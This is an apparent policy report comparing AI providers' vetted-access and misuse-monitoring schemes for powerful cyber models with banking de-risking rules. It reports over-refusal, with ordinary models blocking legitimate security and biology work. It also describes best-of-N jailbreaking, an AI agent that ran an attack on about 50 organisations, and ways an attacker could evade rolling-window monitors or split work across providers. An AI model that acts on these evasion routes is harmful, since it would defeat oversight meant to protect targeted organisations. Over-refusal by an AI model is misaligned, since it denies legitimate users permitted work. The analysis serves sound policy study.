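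Biology has followed a similar path, but later. Anthropic's Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use the weaker Opus models. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, but gives no criteria, levels or review times. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a security firm with Red Team Access is still subject to the ordinary filters if it asks about viruses that infect people.

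### Who gets left out?

The main complaint about these programmes is that they give two companies power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that security firms, which used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete through access to models. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios did not name them, so it is hard to tell whether small firms lost out to large ones. It also noted that selective access lets the providers sell their strongest models while keeping control of them.

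Defenders also complained that ordinary models refused too much of their work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, had accepted in June that Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate security work, and said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. Both providers have since admitted more customers. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which partly answers the worry that large customers can buy access.

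The published criteria are fairer than a private list because a rejected firm can see what it lacks, but they still favour large firms. A firm with 400 testers will hardly notice the cost of an accreditation, managed devices and background checks, while Brackwater has to spread that cost over four testers. Banks' due diligence was a heavier burden for Harbour Remit than for Meridian for the same reason.

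Countries have unequal access too. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access two months later. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand much further abroad. But the US government now helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a Polish grid operator that wanted its testers to have the fewest restrictions would need to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company. Anthropic hasn't published how it and the government divide the decision, or what happens if they disagree.

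### Have the programmes reduced harm?

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. By then, more than 33,000 flaws had been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic based the partners' figure on a survey of a limited number of them and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. That estimate is a guess, because the partners it did not survey may have found fewer flaws than the ones it surveyed.

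Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Two days after announcing the new levels, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The figures also describe invited organisations, many of them very large, so they are weak evidence about firms admitted through an application form.

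OpenAI's evidence is mostly about its models. Riley reports that early research with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and that Mozilla has fixed many of them. This is closer to a measured benefit, because users get the repaired browser. A technology chief at SpecterOps, a security firm and OpenAI customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort, but OpenAI chose the comment for its own announcement.

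There is almost no public evidence on misuse. Neither provider says on its programme pages how many applications it received, what share it approved, or how many approved customers it later removed. Anthropic's half-yearly totals of banned accounts do not separate programme members from other users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. Helton's ransomware test showed that the filters could let through prohibited work, but one case does not show how often approved customers do harm.

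Comparing approved customers with similar firms that were narrowly rejected would be more informative. If approved testers rarely misused their access and fixed more of their clients' flaws than rejected testers did, that would be good evidence for approving more testers. Providers have records of misuse, but they would need the firms' help to count the flaws fixed.

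## Can monitoring take the place of refusal?

A provider that gives a risky customer access needs some way to find out whether the customer misuses it. Harbour Remit's bank could keep the account partly because it would notice the wires to Dubai. An AI provider may see much less, because some businesses buy models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models. Some businesses with confidential data then avoided those models, and within three months Anthropic had announced a replacement arrangement.

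### What a provider can see

Suppose a provider has approved Brackwater Security, the invented Bristol firm, for penetration testing, and a thief takes over one tester's account. The thief asks the model to look for flaws in a hospital's login page, then to write code that exploits one, and a few days later to sort a large file of passwords. Each request resembles work that Brackwater does for its clients, and what the provider notices depends on which data it stores.

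| What the provider stores | What it could notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | A sudden rise in use | What the requests were for |
| The result of an automatic check on each request, but no text | A request for ransomware, or a run of blocked prompts | An attack made up of requests that pass the check |
| All prompts and answers for 30 days | Ordinary requests that add up to a break-in | Steps the thief takes with another provider's model, or spreads over several months |

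Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that only a history reveals. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

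This is a good reason to count failed attempts, but a weaker one to store what customers type. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it might notice that one account had about 297 blocked prompts without having the text of any of them.

Stored text matters more when the provider doesn't block requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real case that Anthropic documented in September, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

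Even a full history may reveal misuse late. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had already collected millions of exchanges.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's storage rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule required every prompt and answer on these models to be stored for 30 days, even when customers bought access through a cloud company. Most customers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their data, but organisations with a zero data retention arrangement could keep it only for older models.

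Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the content or was legally required to keep it. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

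Many regulated businesses accepted the reasons for the rule but still could not use the models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not normally be allowed to.

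A court can also demand data that a provider has stored. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. One organisation it names is the ARC Prize Foundation, which nobody had suggested was dangerous. The foundation tests AI models with secret questions, and it did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

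The rule excluded organisations according to their duties of confidentiality, which have little to do with how likely they are to misuse a model. It therefore burdened honest companies more than it burdened many of the people Anthropic wanted to catch. A law firm with thousands of clients might need months to change its contracts, while a fraudster with a false name has no clients to notify and may accept 30 days of storage if the account will last only a week. Anthropic also grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved, so the rule fell entirely on businesses that had already passed some kind of review. It still served a purpose for them, because approved companies' accounts are valuable to thieves.

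In August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data retention rule, and that the company might lose business unless competitors adopted something similar, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and said on 19 August that it could monitor its most advanced models safely without storing business customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026).

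Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from businesses. Competition with OpenAI may have sped up the announcement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because security chiefs at large US banks had already spent months working with Anthropic on the design. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

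### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a division of labour in which the customer keeps the records and Anthropic supplies the software that checks them. For a customer that chooses all the options, it works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
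2. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a login.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the original records and decides what to do. No one at Anthropic reads them.

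Wells Fargo's security chief said this gave the bank what it had asked for, because the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection. But customers have to trust the software, which must decrypt text to check it. Anthropic's systems therefore process the unencrypted data, and the promise is only that its employees will not see it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its system's design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, which was before either system launched.

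Anthropic did not give the length of the rolling window when it announced the system. Secrecy has some value, because an attacker who knew the length could leave longer gaps between steps. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the software will catch.

The customer also takes on work that Anthropic used to do. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for storage and needs someone to investigate the alerts. Wells Fargo already has a team for this, but Brackwater would have to take one of its four testers off paid work.

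### When the customer is the abuser

Suppose a ransomware gang registers a software company and manages to qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If the monitoring software detects an attack, it alerts the gang. The gang also controls the stored records, and only its members have a right to read them.

Anthropic has other ways to catch the gang. Its filters still check each request as it arrives, and it can ban accounts that break its rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states this explicitly for the temporary zero-retention arrangement, which Anthropic can also withdraw in response to misuse. But Anthropic did not explain in its September announcement whether it receives a copy of the alerts from the wider check, or how it would prove a violation when its staff cannot read the evidence.

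The design makes more sense for the large companies that helped shape it. At a bank, the abuser is more likely to be a thief with a stolen login, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. The bank's security team wants to stop all three, and it can investigate better than Anthropic could because it can find out who was logged in and what that person was supposed to be doing.

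This type of monitoring therefore works best for customers a provider already has good reason to trust. It can replace the 30-day rule for a hospital, but it cannot make up for weak checks on a company that might be a front for criminals.

### Availability and OpenAI's version

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec reports that eligible organisations can use it when they buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and that support for Microsoft's cloud is coming. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic also requires Bedrock customers to use the system if they want special access for security work.

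OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, began reaching customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. Citing OpenAI's technical guide, Convective says the system saves an exchange only if a classifier flags it or it falls into a sample. The system encrypts each saved exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where it must remain for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index showing where to find it.

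A customer with this system stores less sensitive material than one that keeps every exchange. But the record of an attack made up of harmless-looking steps may have gaps, because the classifier and the sample could both miss some of the same steps. How serious this is depends on the classifier's sensitivity and the sample's size.

OpenAI is clearer about what it learns from an alert. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse but none of the text, and can use this to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that wants to appeal can look up the exchange and share it with OpenAI. Honest customers would often have good reason to do so, but OpenAI would have to judge dishonest customers, who have no such reason, from the category and severity alone.

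For severe risks, OpenAI has reserved the right to go further by withdrawing zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models, then storing and reading exchanges that its classifiers flag. This lets it investigate a customer it suspects, but it must first tell the customer in writing. A gang that received such a notice would probably stop using the account, which would at least end the misuse there.

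In August, when Anthropic still stored the data itself, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. OpenAI's engineers do not regard the problem as solved, and Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals and incident handling among the remaining challenges.

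### What a bank can do that an AI provider can't

A bank can investigate a customer without the customer's help because it holds the payment records and its own analysts read them. It can report what it finds to the government.

| | Harbour Remit's bank | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | The bank | The customer | The customer |
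| Whose software checks them | The bank's | Anthropic's, sometimes run by a cloud company | OpenAI's |
| Who reads the details after an alert | The bank's analyst | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the supplier's staff learn | Everything in the payment records | No content; Anthropic's announcement does not say whether they see the alert | Category and severity |
| Who receives a report of suspicion | FinCEN | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |

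The bank could also compare Harbour Remit's payments with what the company had told it to expect. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask some customers about their plans, but neither says, in describing its monitoring, that it compares a customer's traffic with those answers. The comparison would be harder for AI than for payments, because a company may reasonably use the same model for contracts one day and software the next.

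FinCEN receives reports from many banks, so it can connect a customer's accounts at two of them. AI providers have no equivalent body to report to. If the thief in Brackwater's account used Claude to find a flaw and an OpenAI model to exploit it, each provider would see only one of the two steps.

US law also forbids the bank from telling Harbour Remit that it has reported the company, so that a guilty customer is not warned. Both AI systems, by contrast, send the alert to the customer. This helps if a thief has broken into the customer's account, but it gives a warning to a customer who is the criminal.

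### Does any law require providers to report customers?

US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible material of this kind and has staff review them, even for customers with zero data retention. A provider can therefore offer zero data retention and still meet a legal duty to report, at least when the duty covers a narrow category.

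Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, in describing its monitoring, mentions a broader duty to report suspicious customers, though some state or country may have one. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophic harm or a loss of control over a model that injures someone, so a provider that only suspects a customer of planning an attack would not have to report it. The US Commerce Department's 2024 plan for cloud companies was closer to the banking rules, but it covered only foreign customers and remained a proposal.

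A general duty to report would help most in the case that the new systems handle worst, because the warning would go to someone other than the abuser. But AI providers might file needless reports as a precaution, as some banks did, and the prompts involved could contain a patient's history or a client's legal strategy. Under the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have just introduced, their staff could not read the exchange to check the suspicion before reporting it.

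## What did financial regulators do about de-risking, and did it work?

Financial regulators mostly tried to persuade banks to keep higher-risk customers, and they gave some customers new rights when a bank refused them or closed their accounts. The European Union's banking regulator has since reported a decline in unjustified de-risking, but nobody has shown which reform, if any, was responsible.

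In the earlier example, a fine on another bank turned Harbour Remit's account from a profit of $2,000 a year into a loss of $3,500. A reform has to make up that loss before the bank has a financial reason to keep the account.

| What changes (invented figures) | Bank's revenue | Cost of checks | Expected penalty | Left for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12,000 | $13,500 | $2,000 | −$3,500 |
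| The bank no longer fears a penalty but keeps the extra checks | $12,000 | $13,500 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| The bank returns to its ordinary checks | $12,000 | $9,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | $12,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

Even with a promise that it would not be punished, the bank would have to believe that its ordinary checks were sufficient, because the extra checks alone cost more than Harbour Remit pays.

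### Clearer guidance

FATF has told banks since 2014 to decide case by case whether to drop a customer. FATF (2015) also addressed banks' fear of penalties by advising supervisors to respond proportionately to a bank's failures. At the time, FATF was working on further guidance to help money transmitters manage their risks, banks assess transmitters, and governments supervise them.

FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) described de-risking as still a challenge for many sectors despite years of efforts to address it. The synopsis attributed de-risking mainly to low profits and treated money-laundering rules as only a related factor. FATF writes the international standards behind those rules, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though other researchers have reached a similar one.

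American guidance has a similar record. In 2005, FinCEN and the banking regulators explained how banks could serve money transmitters, but about three-quarters of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused money services businesses between 2014 and 2016. More might have done so without the guidance. According to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*, the US Treasury's only policy response for years was to repeat its support for the risk-based approach. Banks referred questions back to the Treasury, and each side blamed the other.

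Congress then ordered the Treasury to write a strategy, which it published in April 2023. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* (Rosenberg, 2023) reports that the Treasury consulted more than three dozen organisations. The Treasury concluded that banks dropped customers mainly because they were unprofitable, partly due to the cost of compliance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) lists twelve recommendations, including training examiners to be consistent and revising the rules for money services businesses. The Treasury admitted that none was "likely to be transformative on its own", but expected them to help together.

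The law firm Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argued that the Treasury had played down the government's part in making these accounts unprofitable. Banks spend heavily on technical compliance because they think their examiners expect it, whatever the policy statements say. The firm added that new government priorities would save banks money only if examiners accepted less work on everything else. Davis Polk advises banks and so has an interest in this argument, but federal examiners had also told GAO that they were unsure how much checking of money transmitters to expect.

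The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, gave banks a more specific procedure. Under its *Guidelines on policies and controls for the effective management of money laundering* (2023), a bank should not refuse a whole category of customers because the category is risky. It should decide in advance how it could reduce the risk from a customer, at least by monitoring the account more closely or restricting certain services. Before refusing a customer, it should be satisfied that no reasonable measure would work, and record its reasons in case its supervisor asks for them.

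A European bank worried about a money transmitter's new wire transfers to Dubai could therefore cap their number or value, where national law allows, and keep the rest of the account open. The EBA also tells banks to update their view of a customer over time and adjust the services that customer can use, which is a form of graduated access. The guidelines are not quite law, but banks and supervisors must "make every effort to comply" with them.

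A determined bank could still write a careful explanation and close the account. But the procedure means a blanket refusal takes more work, because the bank has to examine each customer first.

### Lighter checks for low-risk customers

FATF's standards used to encourage too much checking. Countries had to require extra checks on high-risk customers, but lighter checks on low-risk ones were optional and came with warnings. The 2021 synopsis acknowledged that this may have deterred governments and banks from using the lighter checks. Banks could be fined for checking too little but risked only money and goodwill by checking too much.

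In February 2025, FATF (2025) changed its standards to require countries to allow and encourage lighter checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must also take account of what a bank already does to control a risk, so that they don't push the bank into "overcompliance". FATF no longer treats dealing with a customer remotely as a possible sign of high risk if the bank has suitable protections.

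Banks must consider varying their checks according to risk, but they don't have to change them. Even if its bank did vary its checks, Harbour Remit might not benefit, because cash and foreign wires are the usual signs of higher risk. It has more to gain from the instruction to supervisors, because if an examiner accepted the bank's ordinary checks as sufficient, the bank would save $4,500 a year and have a reason to keep the account.

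FATF also revised its guidance on access to finance. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, this should remind the people who assess each country's compliance of positions that FATF already held. The reminder could matter because a government that fears a bad assessment has little reason to tell its banks to be less strict. But FATF announced the 2025 changes without a target for new accounts or fewer account closures, so it will be hard to tell whether they worked.

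### Better supervision of the customers themselves

A bank needs to do less checking if it trusts checks done by someone else. Suppose Ohio's inspectors tested Harbour Remit's controls every year and shared the results with its bank. The account would become profitable again if this saved the bank more than $3,500 of the $13,500 it spends on checking the company.

In its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on ‘de-risking’* (2022) and the attached report, the EBA found that banks often drop a sector because they don't trust its companies' money-laundering controls. Some national authorities responded by inspecting those companies more closely, and others gave newly supervised companies a named contact. One authority joined a banking association's meetings in Europe and the United States to reassure foreign correspondent banks. Another brought banks and charities together so that banks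 could learn how charities operate and charities could learn what banks needed from them.

Better supervision did not quickly restore correspondent banking relationships. Authorities in countries with recent scandals or poor international assessments told the EBA that foreign banks kept cutting ties even after significant reforms. The authorities blamed lingering bad impressions, but they were judging their own reforms. The foreign banks may have had good reasons for doubt, or may simply have found the business unprofitable.

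### Notice and reasons

Requiring banks to give notice before closing an account does little to change their decision. Harbour Remit's bank loses $3,500 a year on its account, so keeping it open for another 30 days would cost the bank about $290. That extra time could allow Harbour Remit to find a new bank before the old account closes.

On 28 April 2026, the UK increased the minimum notice banks must give before closing a customer's account from two months to 90 days. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the bank must also explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it. CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688* adds that banks must tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial companies and their customers.

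The longer notice makes that right more useful. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures*, a bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure before the customer can take it further. A customer who complains on the first day of a 90-day notice period could have 34 days left after the bank's deadline, compared with about five under two months' notice. Neither period would have been long enough for the American produce dealer who needed almost seven months to find a new bank.

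The rules have two large gaps. First, they apply only to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so they don't cover a business that opened its account in 2015, though MFMac (2025) expected some banks to extend them to older accounts voluntarily. Second, they have exceptions, including one for closures needed to prevent financial crime, according to Alexander & Co's *New Rules Aim to Curb Sudden Bank Account Closures*. A bank that drops a money transmitter because checks on it cost too much should still give notice and an explanation, but it may give neither if it suspects the transmitter of laundering money, even if the suspicion is wrong.

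That exception reflects a conflict in EU law. Consumers have the right to know why a bank has closed their basic account, but the bank must not tip off a customer it has reported to the authorities. In 2022, the EBA asked legislators to clarify how these rules interact.

Banks can give their reasons to a supervisor without warning the customer. EU law already requires them to do so when they refuse an account to a payment institution, a category that includes many money transmitters. This requirement has worked badly. Some payment institutions told the EBA that banks had refused them, but supervisors had no record of the refusals. Banks had no standard form or clear deadline for reporting, and they did not have to report closing existing accounts. The EBA proposed introducing a standard form and extending the requirement to closures. Better records could also help supervisors test some payment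 institutions' complaint that banks had dropped them because they were competitors.

### A right to a basic account

The EU also gives legal residents a right to ask for a basic payment account, but a bank can refuse if opening it would break money-laundering rules. The law does not explain when it would. In the EBA's work on consumer trends, a large majority of national authorities reported many complaints from people who said that banks had refused them basic accounts, mainly on money-laundering grounds. These complaints were not proven violations, but they suggest that the exception weakened the right for the people who needed it most.

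The EBA tried to narrow the exception in its 2023 guidelines. It said that a basic account is less useful to a criminal because it has fewer functions, so the bank can adjust its checks accordingly. It also said that banks should not let an online application system reject people automatically. Banks should specify which other documents they will accept from refugees and others without the usual papers. These could include an expired ID where national law permits. The EBA (2023) said that for such customers access to an account could be "a matter of survival".

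This right belongs to individuals, so it would not help a company like Harbour Remit. Payment institutions in the EU have a separate right to bank accounts on "objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate" terms, but the EBA found that countries interpreted it differently. In the UK, banks must now also give reasons for refusing a basic account application, according to A&O Shearman's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*.

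### Limits on refusing for reputation

The most recent American reforms mainly target account closures for political or religious reasons. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The next month the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that "politicized or unlawful debanking" could count against a bank when it applied to open a branch or merge. It could also lower the bank's rating for serving its local community, according to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025).

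In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that removes reputation risk from their supervision of banks. Officials at the two agencies may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but unpopular business that the officials think could damage the bank's reputation (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026).

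The FDIC and OCC admitted that they had never clearly defined which customers posed a reputation risk. As a result, supervision had sometimes reflected the views of individual staff, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). That is a good reason to prohibit the use of reputation risk, because banks can't tell how to comply with a standard that isn't clearly defined.

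The rule will probably do less for money transmitters than for gun sellers or payday lenders, because it restricts what officials may ask of banks but still lets a bank decide that an account isn't worth the cost of compliance checks. Earlier limits on officials also give reason for doubt. Banks kept closing accounts after the FDIC began in 2015 to require written approval for examiners' recommendations.

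The OCC was still reviewing complaints about the largest national banks when the rule came out, according to the Comptroller's statement. Counting the customers who get their accounts back would test the policy more directly than counting the rules the agencies change.

### Has access improved?

Regulators began most of these reforms without reliable figures on the scale of de-risking. The EBA concluded in 2022 that it could not quantify de-risking because no comprehensive statistics existed and many customers never complained. A significant share of national authorities had not yet assessed the scale in their own countries. The Treasury's 2023 recommendations included starting to measure changes in banks' relationships with money services businesses, charities and foreign banks.

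The most encouraging evidence comes from the EU, where the EBA (2025) reviewed money laundering risks using data from 2022 to 2024, including answers from 52 national authorities. The Payments Association's *EBA opinion on money laundering and terrorist financing risks* describes a "positive trend" of declining unwarranted de-risking in that review. Supervisors are well placed to notice a change in banks' behaviour, but the size of the decline is hard to judge without earlier statistics. They may also have heard less about the problem because dropped customers had stopped complaining.

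The timing makes it difficult to credit the EBA's guidelines. The EBA published them at the end of March 2023, and they took effect three months after being translated into the EU's languages, so they were not in force for at least the first half of the period. Banks could have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the guidelines, or because of national reforms or better profits.

The British notice rules are better suited to a study, because businesses have a right to the longer notice only for accounts opened on or after 28 April 2026. Researchers could compare businesses that opened accounts at the same bank just before and just after the rules took effect, and measure how long each group went without banking after a closure. They would have to leave out banks that extended the rules to older accounts. There can't be much of this evidence yet, since even an account opened and given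 notice on the first day would have stayed open until 27 July.

### Should a bank have to keep a customer it can't assess?

Guidance is unlikely to persuade a bank to keep an account if the bank alone bears the consequences of a mistake. If Harbour Remit sends money for a criminal, its bank may have to pay a penalty, but the officials who encouraged the bank to keep the account won't. Closing the account mostly hurts Harbour Remit and its clients. FATF can say that it doesn't expect perfection, but each country's authorities decide whom to fine.

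A government could change this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a bank from penalties if it has carried out a specified set of checks. The bank would also know how much checking is enough. In the invented example, these two changes together turn a loss of $3,500 into a profit of $3,000. The Treasury's fact sheet does not recommend a safe harbour, although Rosenberg spoke of giving banks better incentives. Under a safe harbour, banks might do the listed checks and ignore anything else that looked wrong.

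Regulators could instead force banks to keep such customers. But some banks cannot tell whether a customer is honest. The bank near the Mexican border, for example, could not trace the cash from used-clothing buyers. The EBA also found that some banks lack the expertise to assess some kinds of business. If the law made such a bank keep the account, it would have to accept transactions it did not understand, or spend more on checking the customer than the customer paid and recover the difference from other customers. It might also lose its correspondent bank, which would hurt all its clients.

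FATF's standards require a bank to end a relationship when it cannot reduce the risk, so an unconditional right to an account would conflict with them. The EBA's approach seems more sensible for business customers because the bank has to look for a workable limit but can still refuse if there isn't one. But it doesn't solve the problem of cost, and a small transmitter may need help with that before any bank will accept it as a customer.

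### What an AI access scheme could copy

AI providers could adapt most of these measures, but the evidence from banking is a reason to treat them as experiments.

| Feature | What an AI provider could do | Evidence from banking |
|---|---|---|
| Try limits before refusing | Offer a weaker model, a lower volume of use or access for one approved project | The EBA reported less unwarranted de-risking, but the cause is unknown |
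| Lighter checks for low risk | Ask for fewer documents when a customer wants only ordinary office work | FATF's stronger rules date from 2025, and it announced no measure of success |
| Outside inspection of customers | Accept an independent security audit that several providers recognise | Some foreign banks kept cutting ties after countries improved supervision |
| Notice and specific reasons | Warn a customer before ending access, unless the provider suspects misuse | Britain's longer notice covers only contracts made since April 2026 |
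| A guaranteed basic service | Give any lawful business access to a less capable model | EU residents often complained that banks had refused them basic accounts |
| A standard record of refusals | Report the number of refused businesses and the reasons to an outside body | Banks' reports to supervisors missed some refusals when there was no common form |

Limited access may be easier to offer in AI than in banking. A bank can cap Harbour Remit's transfers, but even a small transfer could pay for a crime. An AI provider can give a customer a model that is much worse at hacking, and Anthropic already lets security firms that fail its special checks keep using its generally available models. Under a rule like the EBA's, Anthropic would also have to consider whether a limited service could address its concerns about Tern Systems, the Auckland software company with a Chinese parent, before refusing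 the company.

An AI provider that gives customers 90 days' notice before cutting them off would need an exception like the British one for financial crime, because a ransomware gang could do a great deal of damage with a strong model in that time. But a company that loses access because of a new ownership rule or a missing document doesn't pose the same danger, and a few weeks' notice would give it time to correct the problem or move its product to another model.

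Recording refusals would take the least work of these measures. Providers already ask applicants for their business details and intended use, so they could also record how many they turn away and why. If they start before changing their rules, researchers will have the baseline that the EBA lacked in 2022.

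## When is refusal better than conditional access?

Refusal is better when the harm it prevents outweighs what honest applicants lose. Refusal usually prevents less harm than a dishonest applicant could do, because safeguards would have stopped some of that harm under conditional access, and the applicant may do some of it anyway with another model.

### A simple rule

The rule below puts these amounts in dollars. It is this reference's own illustration, and all its figures are invented. Refuse when:

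p × [(1 − m) × H − d × G] + K > (1 − p) × L

- p is the chance that the applicant is malicious.
- H is the harm a malicious applicant would do with unmonitored access.
- m is the share of H that the provider's safeguards prevent.
- d is the chance that a malicious applicant moves elsewhere if refused.
- G is the harm it would do there.
- K is the vetting cost that the provider saves by refusing.
- L is what a legitimate applicant loses by being refused.

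Refusal is better than conditional access when the expected harm it prevents, plus the money saved on vetting, exceeds the expected loss to legitimate customers. Suppose a security firm has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious and, if malicious, could do $10 million of harm. Safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of that, leaving $2 million. If the provider refuses the malicious firm, there is a 60 per cent chance that the firm does $2 million of harm with another model, an expected $1.2 million. Refusal therefore prevents $800,000 of harm if the firm is malicious, or $8,000 given the 1 per cent chance that it is. The provider also saves $5,000 on vetting, which brings the expected benefit of refusal to $13,000. A legitimate firm would lose $20,000 if refused, an expected loss of $19,800 given the 99 per cent chance that the firm is legitimate. Because the expected loss exceeds the benefit,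 the provider should give the firm conditional access.

| Case | Harm that safeguards prevent (m) | Harm elsewhere (G) | Refusal saves | Refusal costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards | 80% | $2 million | $13,000 | $19,800 | Admit |
| Weaker safeguards | 50% | $2 million | $43,000 | $19,800 | Refuse |
| Weaker safeguards, better substitute | 50% | $8 million | $7,000 | $19,800 | Admit |

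In the first case, the decision would change if p rose above about 1.8 per cent or m fell below about 73 per cent. Probably no provider can measure either number that precisely.

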